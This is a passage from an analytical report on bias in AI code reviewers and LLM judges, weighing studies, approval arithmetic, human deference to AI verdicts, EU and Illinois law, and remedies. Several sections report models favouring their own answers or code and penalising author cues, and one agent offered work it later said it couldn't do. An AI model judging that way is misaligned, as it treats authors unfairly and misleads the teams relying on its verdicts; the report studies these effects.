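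Studying a single reviewer avoids part of this problem. In *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026) studied CodeRabbit, a review tool that labels its own comments by type. It suggested restructuring code that already worked in 35.0% of its comments on pull requests by Anthropic's Claude Code and 10.5% of its comments on Copilot's. The 95% range for this difference, 23 to 26 percentage points, is too narrow because it treats every comment as independent. The published counts work out to about twelve comments per Claude Code pull request and fewer than three per Copilot one. This difference also suggests that the two agents were submitting very different changes, which could explain the different mix of comments without any bias.

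Selvanayagam and Ghaleb also checked whether AI products go easier on their own work. Copilot left an average of 2.35 comments on its own pull requests and 1.49 on those by other products. Amazon Q and Devin, two other coding agents, also commented more on their own pull requests, while Codex showed almost no difference. If comments are criticisms, this is the opposite of what we would expect from self-preference. But most of the gap came from a minority of pull requests with very many comments, and the researchers could not match the two groups for size or quality. Products also don't correspond one-to-one with models, since different products can share a model and a single product can use several.

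The largest collection of review conversations contains little evidence on this point. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) covers 278,790 conversations from 300 projects. AI agents started 154,469 of them on code written by people, but only 928 on code written by agents. In 872 of those 928, the agent was commenting on its own pull request, which leaves 56 in which one AI product reviewed another's work.

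All of these comparisons count comments or conversations, not approvals, and the data predate Copilot's option to approve pull requests. The comparisons also don't separate newcomers from regular contributors or include an independent measure of code quality.

### Why a gap in approvals isn't evidence of bias

Approval records alone would not show whether an AI reviewer is biased against some authors. Suppose the reviewer treats all authors alike and approves 90% of small changes and 60% of large ones. If 80% of regular contributors' changes are small, their approval rate is 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 60 = 84%. If only half of newcomers' changes are small, their rate is 75%, and the nine-point gap comes entirely from the size of the changes.

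The same arithmetic can hide a real bias. If newcomers sent only small changes, and the reviewer approved 84% of them but 90% of everyone else's small changes, both groups would have an overall approval rate of 84%.

Authors also differ in the tasks they take on and in how well they know the project. A researcher can adjust for whatever is in the record, such as the number of changed lines, but the record rarely includes a good measure of quality. Some adjustments can also hide the bias being studied. If a reviewer has treated someone unfairly for a year, that person's history of rejections is partly a result of the bias, so comparing them only with people who have equally bad histories would remove some of the effect.

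### A favouritism that mostly disappeared

Peer review of research papers is a real example of how such a comparison can mislead. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) examines whether reviewers who use AI are more lenient toward papers whose authors used it. The study counts a paper or review as AI-assisted if its vocabulary suggests that a model wrote more than 15% of the text. The table gives the average ratings at ICLR in 2024 and 2025, on a scale from 1 to 10.

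| | Human-written review | AI-assisted review | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human-written paper | 5.12 | 5.37 | 0.25 |
| AI-assisted paper | 4.15 | 4.78 | 0.63 |

AI-assisted reviews gave higher scores to both AI-assisted papers and other papers. *The AI Review Lottery* (2024) had found something similar at an earlier stage of AI use. When two reviews gave the same paper different scores, the AI-assisted review gave the higher score in 53.4% of pairs. In the table, AI-assisted papers also gained 0.38 points more from AI-assisted reviews than other papers did, which could be a sign of bias. This difference was highly significant, and adjusting for the paper's subject area hardly changed it.

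But the AI-assisted papers were also weaker on average. Sharma and colleagues set aside one human review of each paper as a measure of its quality. Among papers rated 3 or lower in that review, 6.2% were AI-assisted, compared with 2.2% of those rated 8 or higher. Scores for weak papers in general were about 0.4 to 0.5 points higher in AI-assisted reviews than in human ones, while scores for good papers were hardly higher. A group with many weak papers would therefore gain more from AI-assisted reviewers, even if the reviewers did not know how the papers had been written.

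Sharma and colleagues then compared the two ratings of each paper that had received both kinds of review. The extra leniency towards AI-assisted papers fell from 0.38 points to 0.10, with a p-value of 0.058. When they divided the papers into four quality groups, the difference wasn't significant in any of them. They conclude that AI-assisted reviewers are lenient towards weak papers rather than towards AI-assisted ones.

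This is probably right, but the evidence doesn't rule out some favouritism. The four groups contained only 29 to 173 AI-assisted papers each, too few to detect a modest preference. A regression within the same groups found that AI-assisted papers of middling quality received about 0.5 extra points, and that result was significant. I trust the comparison of two reviews of one paper more, because the regression compares different papers, which may differ in ways a single human rating doesn't capture.

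Sharma and colleagues also had GPT-4o review ICLR 2025 papers with no human involved. Its ratings were higher than the human ratings by 2.25 points for AI-assisted papers and 1.62 points for the rest, a statistically significant difference. However, GPT-4o rated nearly every paper between 6 and 7, whatever its quality, which would make it seem to favour any group whose papers people rate lower. For example, a reviewer that gave every paper a 6.5 would seem 3.5 points too generous to a paper that people rate 3, but only half a point too generous to one that they rate 6. Among accepted papers, where the two groups were of similar quality, the difference disappeared.

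### Gender and human reviewers

Model reviewers replace people or work beside them, so a team deciding whether to use one also needs to know how fair its human reviewers are. The best-known evidence concerns gender, and the findings depend heavily on how each study accounted for code quality.

Terrell and colleagues (2017), in *Gender differences and bias in open source*, analysed about three million GitHub pull requests from 2010 to 2015. GitHub doesn't ask for users' gender, so the researchers looked up users' email addresses on Google+, a social network where many had stated it. Projects merged 78.7% of women's pull requests and 74.6% of men's. Women's changes were larger, with a median of 29 added lines compared with 20, so easier changes don't explain women's higher merge rate.

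The evidence for bias comes from outsiders, people who are not owners or collaborators of the project. Women's acceptance rate was 12.0% lower when their profile made their gender apparent than when it didn't, while men's was 3.8% lower. People who choose to show a photo and a real name may differ in other ways from those who don't, so the researchers matched women's pull requests with similar ones from men, using recorded features such as the number of changes. After matching, men's acceptance rate was 1.2% higher than women's when gender was apparent, and about the same when it wasn't.

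Matching can't adjust for whether the code worked, because the records didn't include that. The remaining gap is also small. For comparison, changing 20 files instead of 10 went with a 2.0% lower acceptance rate in the same data. In PeerJ's *Review History*, one reviewer saw a "trivial difference (if any)" after matching. The reviewer was still not convinced that bias was the cause after the authors revised the paper.

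In *Biases and Differences in Code Review using Medical Imaging and Eye-Tracking*, Huang, Leach and colleagues (2020) showed 37 computer science students 60 real pull requests. To control for quality, they gave the same change a man's profile for some students and a woman's profile or a machine label for others. The students spent less time on changes labelled as a woman's and were more likely to accept them. They were less likely to accept changes labelled as a machine's. Afterwards, the students acknowledged a bias against machines but not one related to gender.

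Since the code was the same under each label, differences in quality can't explain these results. But the setting was very different from a working team's. The students lay in a brain scanner, saw the author's profile for five seconds before each pull request, and had 25 seconds to read the change. Their preference for code labeled as a woman's shows that a label can influence people, but not how a colleague would treat a woman whose code they read every week.

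Amer, Craig and Van Effenterre treat quality most thoroughly in *Decoding Gender Bias* (2024), a study of 60,000 mock job interviews on a website where programmers practise by interviewing each other over video. Women's ratings for code quality and problem solving were 12% of a standard deviation lower than men's. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the average woman's rating would be at about the 45th percentile of men's ratings.

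Automated tests of the code explained about half of the gap. Showing the test results to the interviewers raised everyone's ratings but didn't narrow the gap. The researchers then took code written in these interviews and had computer science students rate it without any video. Some students saw the author's first name and others saw only the initials, and neither group's ratings showed a gender gap.

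In this second experiment, students who saw only initials did not rate women's code lower, which suggests that the women had not written worse code or used a style that readers disliked. There was also no gap among students who saw first names, which suggests that a woman's name alone was not enough to cause bias. Amer and colleagues conclude that the bias arises from live interaction, and the gap in the live sessions grew with the length of the session. The students weren't the original interviewers, so differences between the two groups of raters could have contributed to the different results, although the researchers chose students who resembled the website's users.

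This particular bias arose from the video call, so a model that reads only the code would avoid it. For the same reason, hiding names, as Google has tried in its own code reviews, would probably not have helped the women in these interviews. The result also gives no reason to expect women's code to look worse to a reader. That is consistent with the model reviewers that approved women's code slightly more often than men's, though that gap could easily be chance.

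### Code that people believe an AI wrote

The machine label in the brain-scanner study dates from 2020, before most programmers had used a language model. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, ran a newer test with 32 practitioners from 20 organisations. Each reviewed four Python files while a camera tracked their eyes. People had written all the code before October 2021, but some passages were labelled as generated by CodeForgeAI, an invented tool. Each passage had the label for some participants and not for others.

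Participants looked at labelled passages for longer, by up to 60% where the code was more complex. The length of their eye movements, which the researchers use as a measure of thoroughness, didn't change. In interviews, 20 of the 32 said they had judged labelled and unlabelled code by the same criteria.

It isn't clear that suspicion of AI caused the extra time. The label also highlighted the passage and included the prompt that had supposedly produced it, and 14 participants used the prompt in their review. Participants may have spent some of the extra time comparing the code with the prompt, which they couldn't do for unlabelled code. The researchers planted faults to make the task realistic but didn't measure how many each participant found, so the study doesn't show whether the extra time made the reviews stricter or better.

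On GitHub, the clearest difference is how people talk to the author. In Duma and colleagues' data, a quarter of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI agent, compared with under 2% on people's pull requests. Zhong and colleagues found that conversations started by human reviewers were 11.8% longer when an agent had written the code. In one such conversation, an agent offered to open a separate pull request and later wrote that it couldn't. The length of a conversation like this reflects the agent's behaviour at least as much as the reviewer's attitude.

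### What developers say about AI review

Surveys reach far more working developers than these experiments do, but they mostly collect opinions. The largest is *Level Up!* by Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), three of whom work at Microsoft. They surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company in July and August 2026 and interviewed 24 others. About 9% of the people they invited responded, so developers with strong views may be overrepresented.

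Of the respondents, 82% had used AI to review code themselves, and 93% had seen an AI review bot comment on a pull request they were reviewing. Of those asked how AI had affected their reviews, 78% said it had improved quality and 68% said it had increased speed.

The survey didn't measure quality or speed, but it did allow one check on these beliefs. Respondents who had used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty keeping up with the number of pull requests than those who hadn't, whereas they might be expected to have less if AI makes review faster. Newman and colleagues suggest that heavy workloads lead people to adopt AI, which is plausible, so the tools could still be helping. Both AI use and difficulty keeping up were self-reported.

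In the survey, 89% of respondents said they checked whether an AI's comments were valid, and only 4% said they mostly ignored them. Zhong and colleagues found that authors in open-source projects adopted 16.6% of explicit code suggestions from AI agents and 56.5% of those from people. These projects differ from the surveyed company, and many AI suggestions may have deserved rejection, but the low adoption rate suggests that many authors don't simply do what an AI reviewer tells them.

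Some interviewees said they adjusted their strictness to the author, looking less closely at code from people with a good record and also considering seniority and expertise. AI has made this harder, because a trusted colleague may submit code they have barely read. One interviewee now reviews every pull request as closely as an intern's. If that habit is spreading, experienced authors are losing a lighter review that newcomers never got, but 24 interviews can't show how common it is.

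*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries about pull requests written largely by AI. Respondents said they wouldn't reject such work just because an AI had written it. They wanted a limited scope, a reason for the change, evidence of testing, and a person who would answer questions and take responsibility afterwards. They said a newcomer's active participation in the review mattered more than the reputation shown on a profile.

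These answers describe the standards that reviewers think they apply, and may miss biases that people don't notice in themselves. The students in the brain scanner, for example, didn't report a gender bias, although their decisions differed by gender. A survey is even less suited to finding bias in an AI reviewer, because developers normally see one review of each change and never learn what the reviewer would have written if the change had been submitted under another name.

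According to Rahman and colleagues, Afroz and colleagues studied 294 projects and estimated that the merge rate for one-time contributors was about 18% lower than it would have been without the growth in AI-generated contributions. Maintainers may have become stricter with newcomers, or newcomers may have started sending worse code, and merge records don't show which.

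## How a small bias becomes an uneven outcome in an engineering team

Most of the biases in the experiments above are small. Changing the university at the top of a paper, for example, usually shifts its score by around 1%. Even a shift this small can matter in code review, because a pull request either passes or goes back to its author, and an engineer may open a few hundred of them in a year. A short calculation shows how large the effect can be.

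### A pass mark and a small penalty

Suppose a model reviewer scores every change and approves those that reach a fixed pass mark. One author's scores follow a bell curve (a normal distribution), and 70% of them reach the mark. A second author's work is equally good, but the reviewer scores it 0.2 standard deviations lower every time. The approval rate is

*approval rate = Φ(m − s),*

where *m* is how far the average unbiased score lies above the pass mark, *s* is the penalty, and Φ(*z*) is the share of a bell curve below *z*, all in standard deviations. An approval rate of 70% means that *m* is 0.524. With the penalty, the rate falls to Φ(0.324), or 62.7%.

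The bias alters the verdict on only about 7 in 100 changes, those that would otherwise have barely passed. With so few affected, neither author is likely to notice the bias from individual reviews.

The table repeats the calculation for stricter and more lenient reviewers. The last column is for an author who resubmits every rejected change until it passes.

| Approval rate without penalty | With penalty | Increase in rejections | Extra review rounds over 200 changes |
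| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 92.6% | 48% | 6 |
| 90% | 86.0% | 40% | 10 |
| 70% | 62.7% | 24% | 33 |
| 50% | 42.1% | 16% | 75 |
| 30% | 23.4% | 9% | 187 |

If a lenient reviewer normally approves 95% of changes, the bias lowers its approval rate by just over 2 percentage points but raises rejections by nearly half. Both figures describe the same bias, so reporting only one can make it look trivial or alarming.

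The penalty of 0.2 is an assumption, since nobody has published a comparable figure for model reviewers that see a human author's name or title on code. The closest figure for human reviewers is from Microsoft engineers, who rated identical code 0.15 standard deviations lower when its author had a junior title. Butler and colleagues found a slightly larger effect, 0.18, on ratings of the author's competence, and expect smaller effects between titles closer in rank.

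Butler and colleagues also tried to estimate how much such a bias matters in practice. An earlier study of more than two million code reviews at Google found that senior engineers' odds of facing heavy pushback were about 62% lower than junior engineers', after adjusting for tenure and features of the change. Butler and colleagues calculate that bias in judging identical code could explain about a third of that difference. They offer this only as a rough illustration, because the calculation uses ratings from an experiment to estimate pushback at a different company.

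### Two hundred changes in a year

If every round of review has the same chance *p* of approval, a change needs 1/*p* rounds on average, or 1.43 rounds at 70% and 1.59 at 62.7%. Over 200 changes, the penalised author needs about 319 rounds instead of 286. The number of changes that need three or more rounds rises from 18 to 28. If the penalised author only has time for 286 rounds, they merge 179 changes instead of 200.

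In practice, authors usually fix what the reviewer complained about, so a second attempt should have a better chance of passing than the first. If 90% of resubmissions pass without the penalty and 86% pass with it, the penalty adds 20 rounds instead of 33.

An earlier rejection could also make the next one more likely if the reviewer can see it. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) had models score the same answers from 0 to 5, with and without a score from a supposed earlier round. The researchers picked that score at random, always below the level needed for acceptance, and concluded that earlier scores compromise the independence of later ones. An author who starts with more rejections would then fall further behind in later rounds.

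The calculation also applies the same penalty to every code change. When Popov changed only the name in a filename, some texts scored higher and others lower, and such effects would partly cancel over a year. Scores in coarse steps also don't follow a bell curve, which is partly why a small average penalty led to so many rejections in Leysen and colleagues' simulated conference.

### Authors who learn what the reviewer likes

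The yearly total assumes that authors never adapt, but they probably will if the penalty is for a harmless style. Mara, the hypothetical engineer who writes few comments, might start adding more after her first 50 changes. She would then have about 8 extra rounds over the year instead of 33. The approval gap would disappear from the records, but she would still be writing comments that her team never asked for.

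Some of the learning also goes unrecorded. An engineering manager told Newman and colleagues that everyone on the team has to run the team's review agent before opening a pull request, and that the manager later runs the same check to see whether they did. Of the survey respondents who were asked about ways to improve AI review, 69% had used or seen this kind of preliminary review. An author who needs three private attempts to satisfy the agent then appears to have passed the first time.

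Adapting can also weaken the review. If an engineer finds a phrase that adds 0.2 standard deviations to the score, the approval rate rises from 70% to 77% even though the code is no better.

A penalty for an author cue is harder to avoid, because nothing in the code caused it. The author can hide the cue, if possible, or submit work 0.2 standard deviations better than a colleague's to get the same score.

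### Whether the verdict decides or only advises

If the reviewer's verdict blocks a merge, the author bears the whole penalty, but a verdict can also matter without rejecting anything. In *Teaching Engineers, Trusting AI* (2026), Sarah Deitke of the language-learning company Duolingo describes a bot that assesses the risk of each pull request, and reports that AI-driven reviews cut the time to merge from 18 hours to 12. If such a bot were biased, some authors' changes would merge more slowly than equally safe changes by others, and no rejection would be recorded.

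An advisory verdict passes on only part of its bias. Suppose a human reviewer copies the AI's verdict in a share *k* of cases, and otherwise judges independently and fairly. The gap between the two authors is then

*gap = k × 7.3 percentage points.*

If people copy half the AI's verdicts, the gap is 3.6 points and the penalised author has about 16 extra rounds a year. If they copy 90%, the author has about 30, nearly as many as if the AI decided alone. How much human oversight helps therefore depends on how often people overrule the AI when it is wrong.

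### How far people follow an AI's opinion

The closest experiment to ordinary code review is by Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*. They planted faults in small Java and Python programs and had 29 developers complete 72 reviews, some from scratch and some starting from a review by GPT-4. The developers kept 89% of the issues GPT-4 had raised. Those who started from its review found a larger number of minor problems than those who started from scratch, but not a larger number of serious ones, and they didn't save time.

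Many of the issues may have been real, so keeping 89% of them doesn't prove that the developers deferred to the AI. Where they looked is a stronger sign of its influence. Developers who worked alone commented on many different parts of the code, whereas those with an AI review concentrated on the places it mentioned. If a biased AI reviewer raised more objections to one author's code, the human reviewer would probably spend more time looking for faults there too. GPT-4 is long out of date, but this result is about how people behave.

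In *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026), five people reviewed AI-generated video adverts with a list of faults from AI judges on the screen. They accepted 75% of the reported faults in how the product looked, but only 46% of these reports matched the marks of people who worked without the list. For at least 29% of these reports, then, the reviewers accepted a fault that the unaided marks did not support. Some of those may have been real faults that people miss without help, and the study was small.

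Much larger effects appear in hiring. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people screened résumés with advice from a simulated AI. Each set of five candidates had two white men, two men who were Asian, Black or Hispanic, and one person without the right qualifications (University of Washington, *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds*, 2025). Without advice, participants chose white and non-white candidates equally often. With biased advice, they followed the AI's preference up to 90% of the time (TechRepublic, *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*). Even people who rated the advice as poor moved towards it by nearly 50 percentage points in some severe-bias conditions.

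The 90% figure is an upper limit, and it comes from a simulated AI with a deliberate racial preference, a far stronger bias than a shift of 0.2 standard deviations. The participants also had only short profiles to judge from, whereas a code reviewer can check whether the AI's objection is true.

But programmers don't always succeed at such checks. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026), 86 Python programmers judged AI-written assertions, statements in a program about what should be true when it runs. They judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases.

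The best evidence that AI assistance can leave decisions unchanged comes from ICML, another large machine-learning conference. In *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned reviewers to a policy that banned language models or to one that allowed limited help. The choice of policy had almost no effect on papers' scores or acceptance. But in a later survey, 22.5% of the reviewers under the ban said they had used a model anyway, which would have diluted any difference. Because the permitted help was limited, the experiment also doesn't show what happens when reviewers see an AI's verdict first.

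Time to deliberate probably matters too. Kaya (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, found that on a real recruitment platform, recruiters' own lists of candidates were fairer by gender than the AI's, and that the lists became fairer when people deliberated more. But 41% of the developers Newman and colleagues surveyed felt pressure to review code faster at least half the time. After using AI for review, 46% worried at least that often that their own review had been insufficient.

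### One shared reviewer or many different ones

Human reviewers also have preferences, but these differ from person to person. Suppose ten people share an engineer's reviews equally, and each leans for or against the engineer's style by a random amount, typically 0.2 standard deviations. Their average leaning is typically about 0.2/√10, or 0.06, and a penalty of that size adds 9 rounds a year instead of 33. A single model has the same bias in every review, so the bias doesn't average out.

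A single AI reviewer can cover a very large organisation. Microsoft's *Enhancing Code Quality at Scale with AI-Powered Code Reviews* describes one assistant that supports more than 90% of the company's pull requests, or over 600,000 a month. If it criticised a harmless habit, an engineer with that habit would probably get the same criticism after moving to another team.

Reviewers' preferences cancel out only if they differ. Senior and junior engineers at Microsoft both seemed to penalize junior titles, and adding more human reviewers would not remove a shared bias like that.

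Using several models may help less than hoped, because their errors overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of the same applicants. If each firm ranked applicants at random, only 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, of applicants would get no interviews. If all the firms used the same ranking, 75% would get none. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none.

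Some of this agreement is reasonable, since good models should agree about who is qualified. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) separated ability from bias by comparing ten models before and after post-training, the stage that teaches a model to follow instructions. Post-training made the models better at choosing applicants by their skills and background. But the share of applicants whom all ten rejected rose from 5.6% to 17.3%, and it ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across demographic groups. The researchers attribute most of that variation to a bias against older applicants.

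Philosophers disagree about how bad it is to use one algorithm everywhere. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that the common objections fail or aren't decisive, and they doubt that the practice increases the risk of shutting people out entirely. Their conclusion seems easier to accept for code review than for hiring, because a developer can resubmit a rejected pull request the next day, while a rejected applicant may have no other route to a job. A shared error is also easier to correct, because one fix reaches every team.

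Using different reviewers creates another problem, because models differ in strictness, as they did on the ICLR papers. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tested 12 language models on marking student essays. Their average strictness differed by up to 219 points on a scale from 0 to 1,000. On another set of essays, the gap between models was 15% to 33% of the scale, while two trained people differed by about 1%.

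In the threshold model, differences in strictness between reviewers can easily have a larger effect than bias. If one team's reviewer is half a standard deviation stricter than another's, equally good engineers have approval rates of 51% and 70%. Over 200 changes, the engineer on the stricter team goes through about 107 more review rounds, more than three times as many as the assumed bias adds. A manager comparing the two engineers' records could easily mistake the gap for a difference in skill.

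### How review records enter performance assessments

Companies already collect the figures such a comparison would need. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses 300 million work events from 718 firms, recorded by a single analytics platform. After a firm adopts AI agents, reviews take longer and contain more comments, and code needs revision more often. An engineer's numbers can therefore get worse because of a decision somebody else made.

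The assumed bias would affect these figures in different ways:

- **Rejections.** Over 200 changes, the penalised author has about 75 first-round rejections instead of 60. Chance alone typically moves that count by 6 or 7, so a manager might reasonably take 75 as a sign of weaker work.
- **Time to merge.** If each extra round adds half a working day, 33 rounds add about 16 days of waiting over the year. The author can work on something else in the meantime, but each change still takes longer on record.
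- **Comments per change.** These would rise if the reviewer explained every extra rejection. But a bias can also leave them unchanged, as it did when Microsoft's engineers rated junior authors lower without leaving more comments.

One person interviewed by Newman and colleagues thought that targets such as merging three pull requests a week might count for more in performance reviews. An engineer whose code goes through extra rounds of review has to do more work to meet the same target.

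Review records can also expose unfair treatment. Code Climate's *Data Driven Performance Reviews* describes a woman whose colleagues said her work was a little slow. Her pull requests did take longer, but the records showed that reviewers kept asking her for minor style changes, which they rarely asked of others. Men's pull requests tended to pass quickly. Code Climate sells the software used in this case, and a single case proves little about how common the problem is. It does show why a manager should read the review comments before concluding from slow merges that an engineer works slowly.

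As of December 2026, there appears to be no published account of a company using an AI code reviewer's scores to appraise its engineers. The closest documented product is Talent Signal, from the personnel software company Rippling. Josh Bersin's *Can AI Do Performance Reviews?* (2024) explains that Talent Signal uses AI to assess engineers from their work on GitHub, including peer reviews, and gives them labels such as "high-performing". The system is given an employee's job level but not their age, gender or length of service. It therefore can't use those details directly, but if earlier reviewers were biased, their bias is already in the records it analyzes.

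*EngThrive* (2026), which describes Microsoft's own measurement system, suggests another reason for caution. It distinguishes productivity from job performance and maintains that productivity can't be measured separately for each individual. An engineer's merge times depend partly on the colleagues who review the code, so they are hard to attribute to one person.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act bans a few uses of AI and imposes its strictest duties on systems it considers high-risk. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including recruitment, decisions about promotion or dismissal, and monitoring or evaluating people's performance at work. A company that supplies such a system will have to manage its risks, document it and design it so that people can oversee it. An employer that uses one will have to inform the workers concerned and assign competent people to oversee it.

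These duties don't apply yet. They start on 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III, according to the timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act*. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them from August 2026. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo considers the amendment mostly cosmetic, and writes in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the EU only bought itself time.

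Whether a code-review tool falls under these rules depends largely on its intended purpose. A tool meant to find bugs is probably outside the employment category, even if it can block a merge, because it evaluates code and not the employee. Using its verdicts to rank engineers could bring it into that category. Mills (2026) notes in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* that a company takes on a supplier's duties if it repurposes someone else's AI system for a high-risk use. A dashboard that scores engineers by their AI approval rates seems to count as such a use. It is less clear whether the Act would cover a manager who looks through an engineer's rejected pull requests before an appraisal.

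An amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act, in effect since 1 January 2026, prohibits employers from using AI in decisions such as promotion, discipline and dismissal if the effect is to discriminate against a protected group. It also requires employers to tell employees about such use. The law could apply to AI verdicts on pull requests if they fed into a promotion decision, though it would not normally apply to a single verdict. A penalty for sparse comments would then raise a legal problem if it fell more heavily on a group such as women or older engineers.

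## Experiments on reducing the bias

To reduce bias, a team can hide the author's identity, disguise the writing, change how the model judges, use several models, or have the reviewer run the code. Experiments on these remedies mostly measure self-preference, strictness or accuracy, so they often show only indirectly whether people would get fairer reviews.

### Hiding the author

Leaving the author out of the prompt removes direct bias only if nothing else reveals who the author is. Human reviewers can often identify the author from other clues. *Engineering Impacts of Anonymous Author Code Review* (Murphy-Hill, Dicker and colleagues, 2021) describes a trial at Google in which 300 engineers used a browser extension that removed authors' names from the review tool and its emails. They completed 5,217 reviews this way and tried to guess the author after approving each change. A control group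 of 95 engineers saw the names as usual.

In ordinary reviews, the engineers guessed correctly 77% of the time. They usually recognised the part of the code or the kind of change, or the author had already contacted them about it. Google also has "readability" reviews, in which a randomly assigned engineer checks that code follows the company's practices for a programming language. In those reviews, the engineers guessed correctly only 5% of the time.

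Even a perfectly anonymous review leaves indirect bias in place. Suppose reviewers take 0.3 points off an author they recognise and another 0.5 points off that author's harmless style. If reviewers recognise the author in a share *g* of reviews, the average penalty is

*penalty = 0.3 × g + 0.5.*

The penalty is 0.8 points when names are visible. When they are hidden, it is 0.73 at the guessing rate for ordinary reviews and 0.51 at the rate for readability reviews. It never drops below 0.5, because hiding names leaves the author's style in the code. Hiding names can also stop reviewers from making allowances. Some engineers in the trial said they could no longer adapt their feedback to the author's background, for example by explaining more to a new colleague.

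A model that reads only the changed lines should be worse at guessing than a colleague who sits in the same meetings.

The trial didn't measure whether bias fell. Afterwards, 31% of the engineers who had reviewed code without seeing the author's name thought this had made their reviews fairer, and 66% saw no difference. In a third of their 198 comments about benefits, they said they had read the code more thoroughly or neutrally because they couldn't rely on the author's expertise. Authors whose names were hidden felt no more fairly treated than authors in the control group, and in readability reviews the control group's authors were more satisfied.

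Murphy-Hill and colleagues conclude that hiding names didn't substantially slow reviews down. Review time rose from 3.5 to 4.4 minutes in the anonymous group and from 4.1 to 4.5 in the control group, and they found no significant difference in a regression. But the regression, as they describe it, also covers the weeks before and after the trial, so it could miss a slowdown that occurred only while names were hidden. Quality didn't seem to suffer, since teams were no more likely to undo changes reviewed anonymously than changes the same engineers reviewed before or after the trial.

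In about 1% of reviews, engineers pressed the extension's button to reveal the author, sometimes to check that the author had permission to make the change. The researchers recommend keeping such a button, showing reviewers the author's time zone, and revealing the author's name after approval.

### Disguising the writing

Even when the author's name is hidden, a model may still favour writing that resembles its own. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tried to make it harder for a model to recognise its own answers. Five models answered multiple-choice questions about long stories and articles and gave a reason for each answer. Each model then judged its own answers against the others'. The researchers focused on cases where the judge's own answer was wrong and the other model's was right.

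In one experiment, another model replaced two words in the judge's answer with synonyms. The judges then chose their own answers less often when those answers were wrong. In a follow-up with four more judges, the share of right choices in these cases rose by 3 to 7 percentage points, for example from 26.8% to 33.5% for Mistral Small. The edit doesn't seem to have worked by making the answers worse. People who compared 500 answers before and after the edit found them equally good, and the same edit had much less effect on judges that had written neither answer.

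These gains make the method look better than it is, because anything that makes a judge less inclined to choose its own answer will help when that answer is wrong and hurt when it is right. Across both kinds of case, accuracy rose for six of the nine judges and fell for three, including a 2.8% drop for DeepSeek-V3.

Self-preference increased when the disguise was more thorough, with the judge paraphrasing the other model's answer so that both answers were in the judge's own style. Mahbub and Feng conclude that once the style is the same, the judge chooses the answer it agrees with. Choosing that answer isn't necessarily favouritism. When Roytburg and colleagues applied their baseline of other models' wrong answers to comparisons between the same five models, Llama 4 Scout still favoured its own wrong answers, but Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B didn't.

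The researchers also tried the idea on short Python programs, which a separate model rewrote in a different coding style. When Llama 3.3 70B compared its own faulty program with a working one by GPT-3.5 Turbo, it chose the working one 23% of the time before the rewrite and 55% afterwards. Llama 3.1 70B improved against three of the six other models and stayed the same against the rest. The samples were small, and one of the reported improvements, from 67% to 83%, could be one more correct choice out of six.

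It isn't clear that the disguise caused these improvements. Llama 3.3 70B correctly told its own programs from GPT-3.5 Turbo's 13.6% of the time before the rewrite and 14.3% afterwards, so the largest improvement came without any drop in recognition. The new style may have made the bug easier to see, or made the program less predictable to the judge and so less appealing.

A team could restyle every pull request before the model reads it. This might also reduce indirect bias by hiding harmless habits such as unusual names, but the experiment didn't test that. The model would also be approving different code from the code the team merges, and restyling can change what a program does. The researchers had to discard about 2% of the rewritten programs because they gave different output from the originals.

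### Swapping the order

When a model compares two candidates, a common precaution is to ask twice, with the order reversed. Let *q* be how much better candidate A really is, *e* the judge's favouritism towards A's author, and *d* the advantage of coming first. The judge's leaning towards A is then

*q + e + d* when A comes first, and *q + e − d* when it comes second.

The average is *q + e*. Swapping cancels the effect of position but leaves favouritism untouched, because the author cue moves with the candidate.

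Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, show how much self-preference can remain when the order of the answers is swapped. They had 20 models answer 100 general questions and judge pairs of answers that two other models had scored as almost equally good. LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer in both orders in 74% of its comparisons. When it compared two other models' answers, it chose a given one in both orders only 43% of the time. The paper uses this 31-point difference as its measure of self-preference. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the difference was 23 points in the opposite direction. Swapping also doubles the number of model calls, and it can't be used on a pull request with no rival version.

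### Judging by written criteria

Yang and colleagues then tested a remedy on four of the models that favoured their own answers. The judge had to choose between the two answers on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity in turn, instead of giving an overall verdict. The answer that won at least three of the five criteria won the comparison. The judge still saw each pair in both orders.

Self-preference fell by an average of 31.5%. Most of the drop came from LongCat-Flash-Chat, where it fell by 69.9%. The average drop for the other three models must have been between about 10% and 19%, depending on how the researchers calculated the overall average. The judges could still tell clearly better answers from worse ones. Simply asking for an explanation before the verdict didn't help, and sometimes made self-preference slightly worse. In Roytburg and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5 7B still had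 a self-preference of 18.9 points on maths problems even when it reasoned first.

It is hard to say how much the criteria contributed, because the paper describes the original method in one place as a single choice between two answers and in another as scoring each answer separately. If the second description is right, the remedy changed two things at once.

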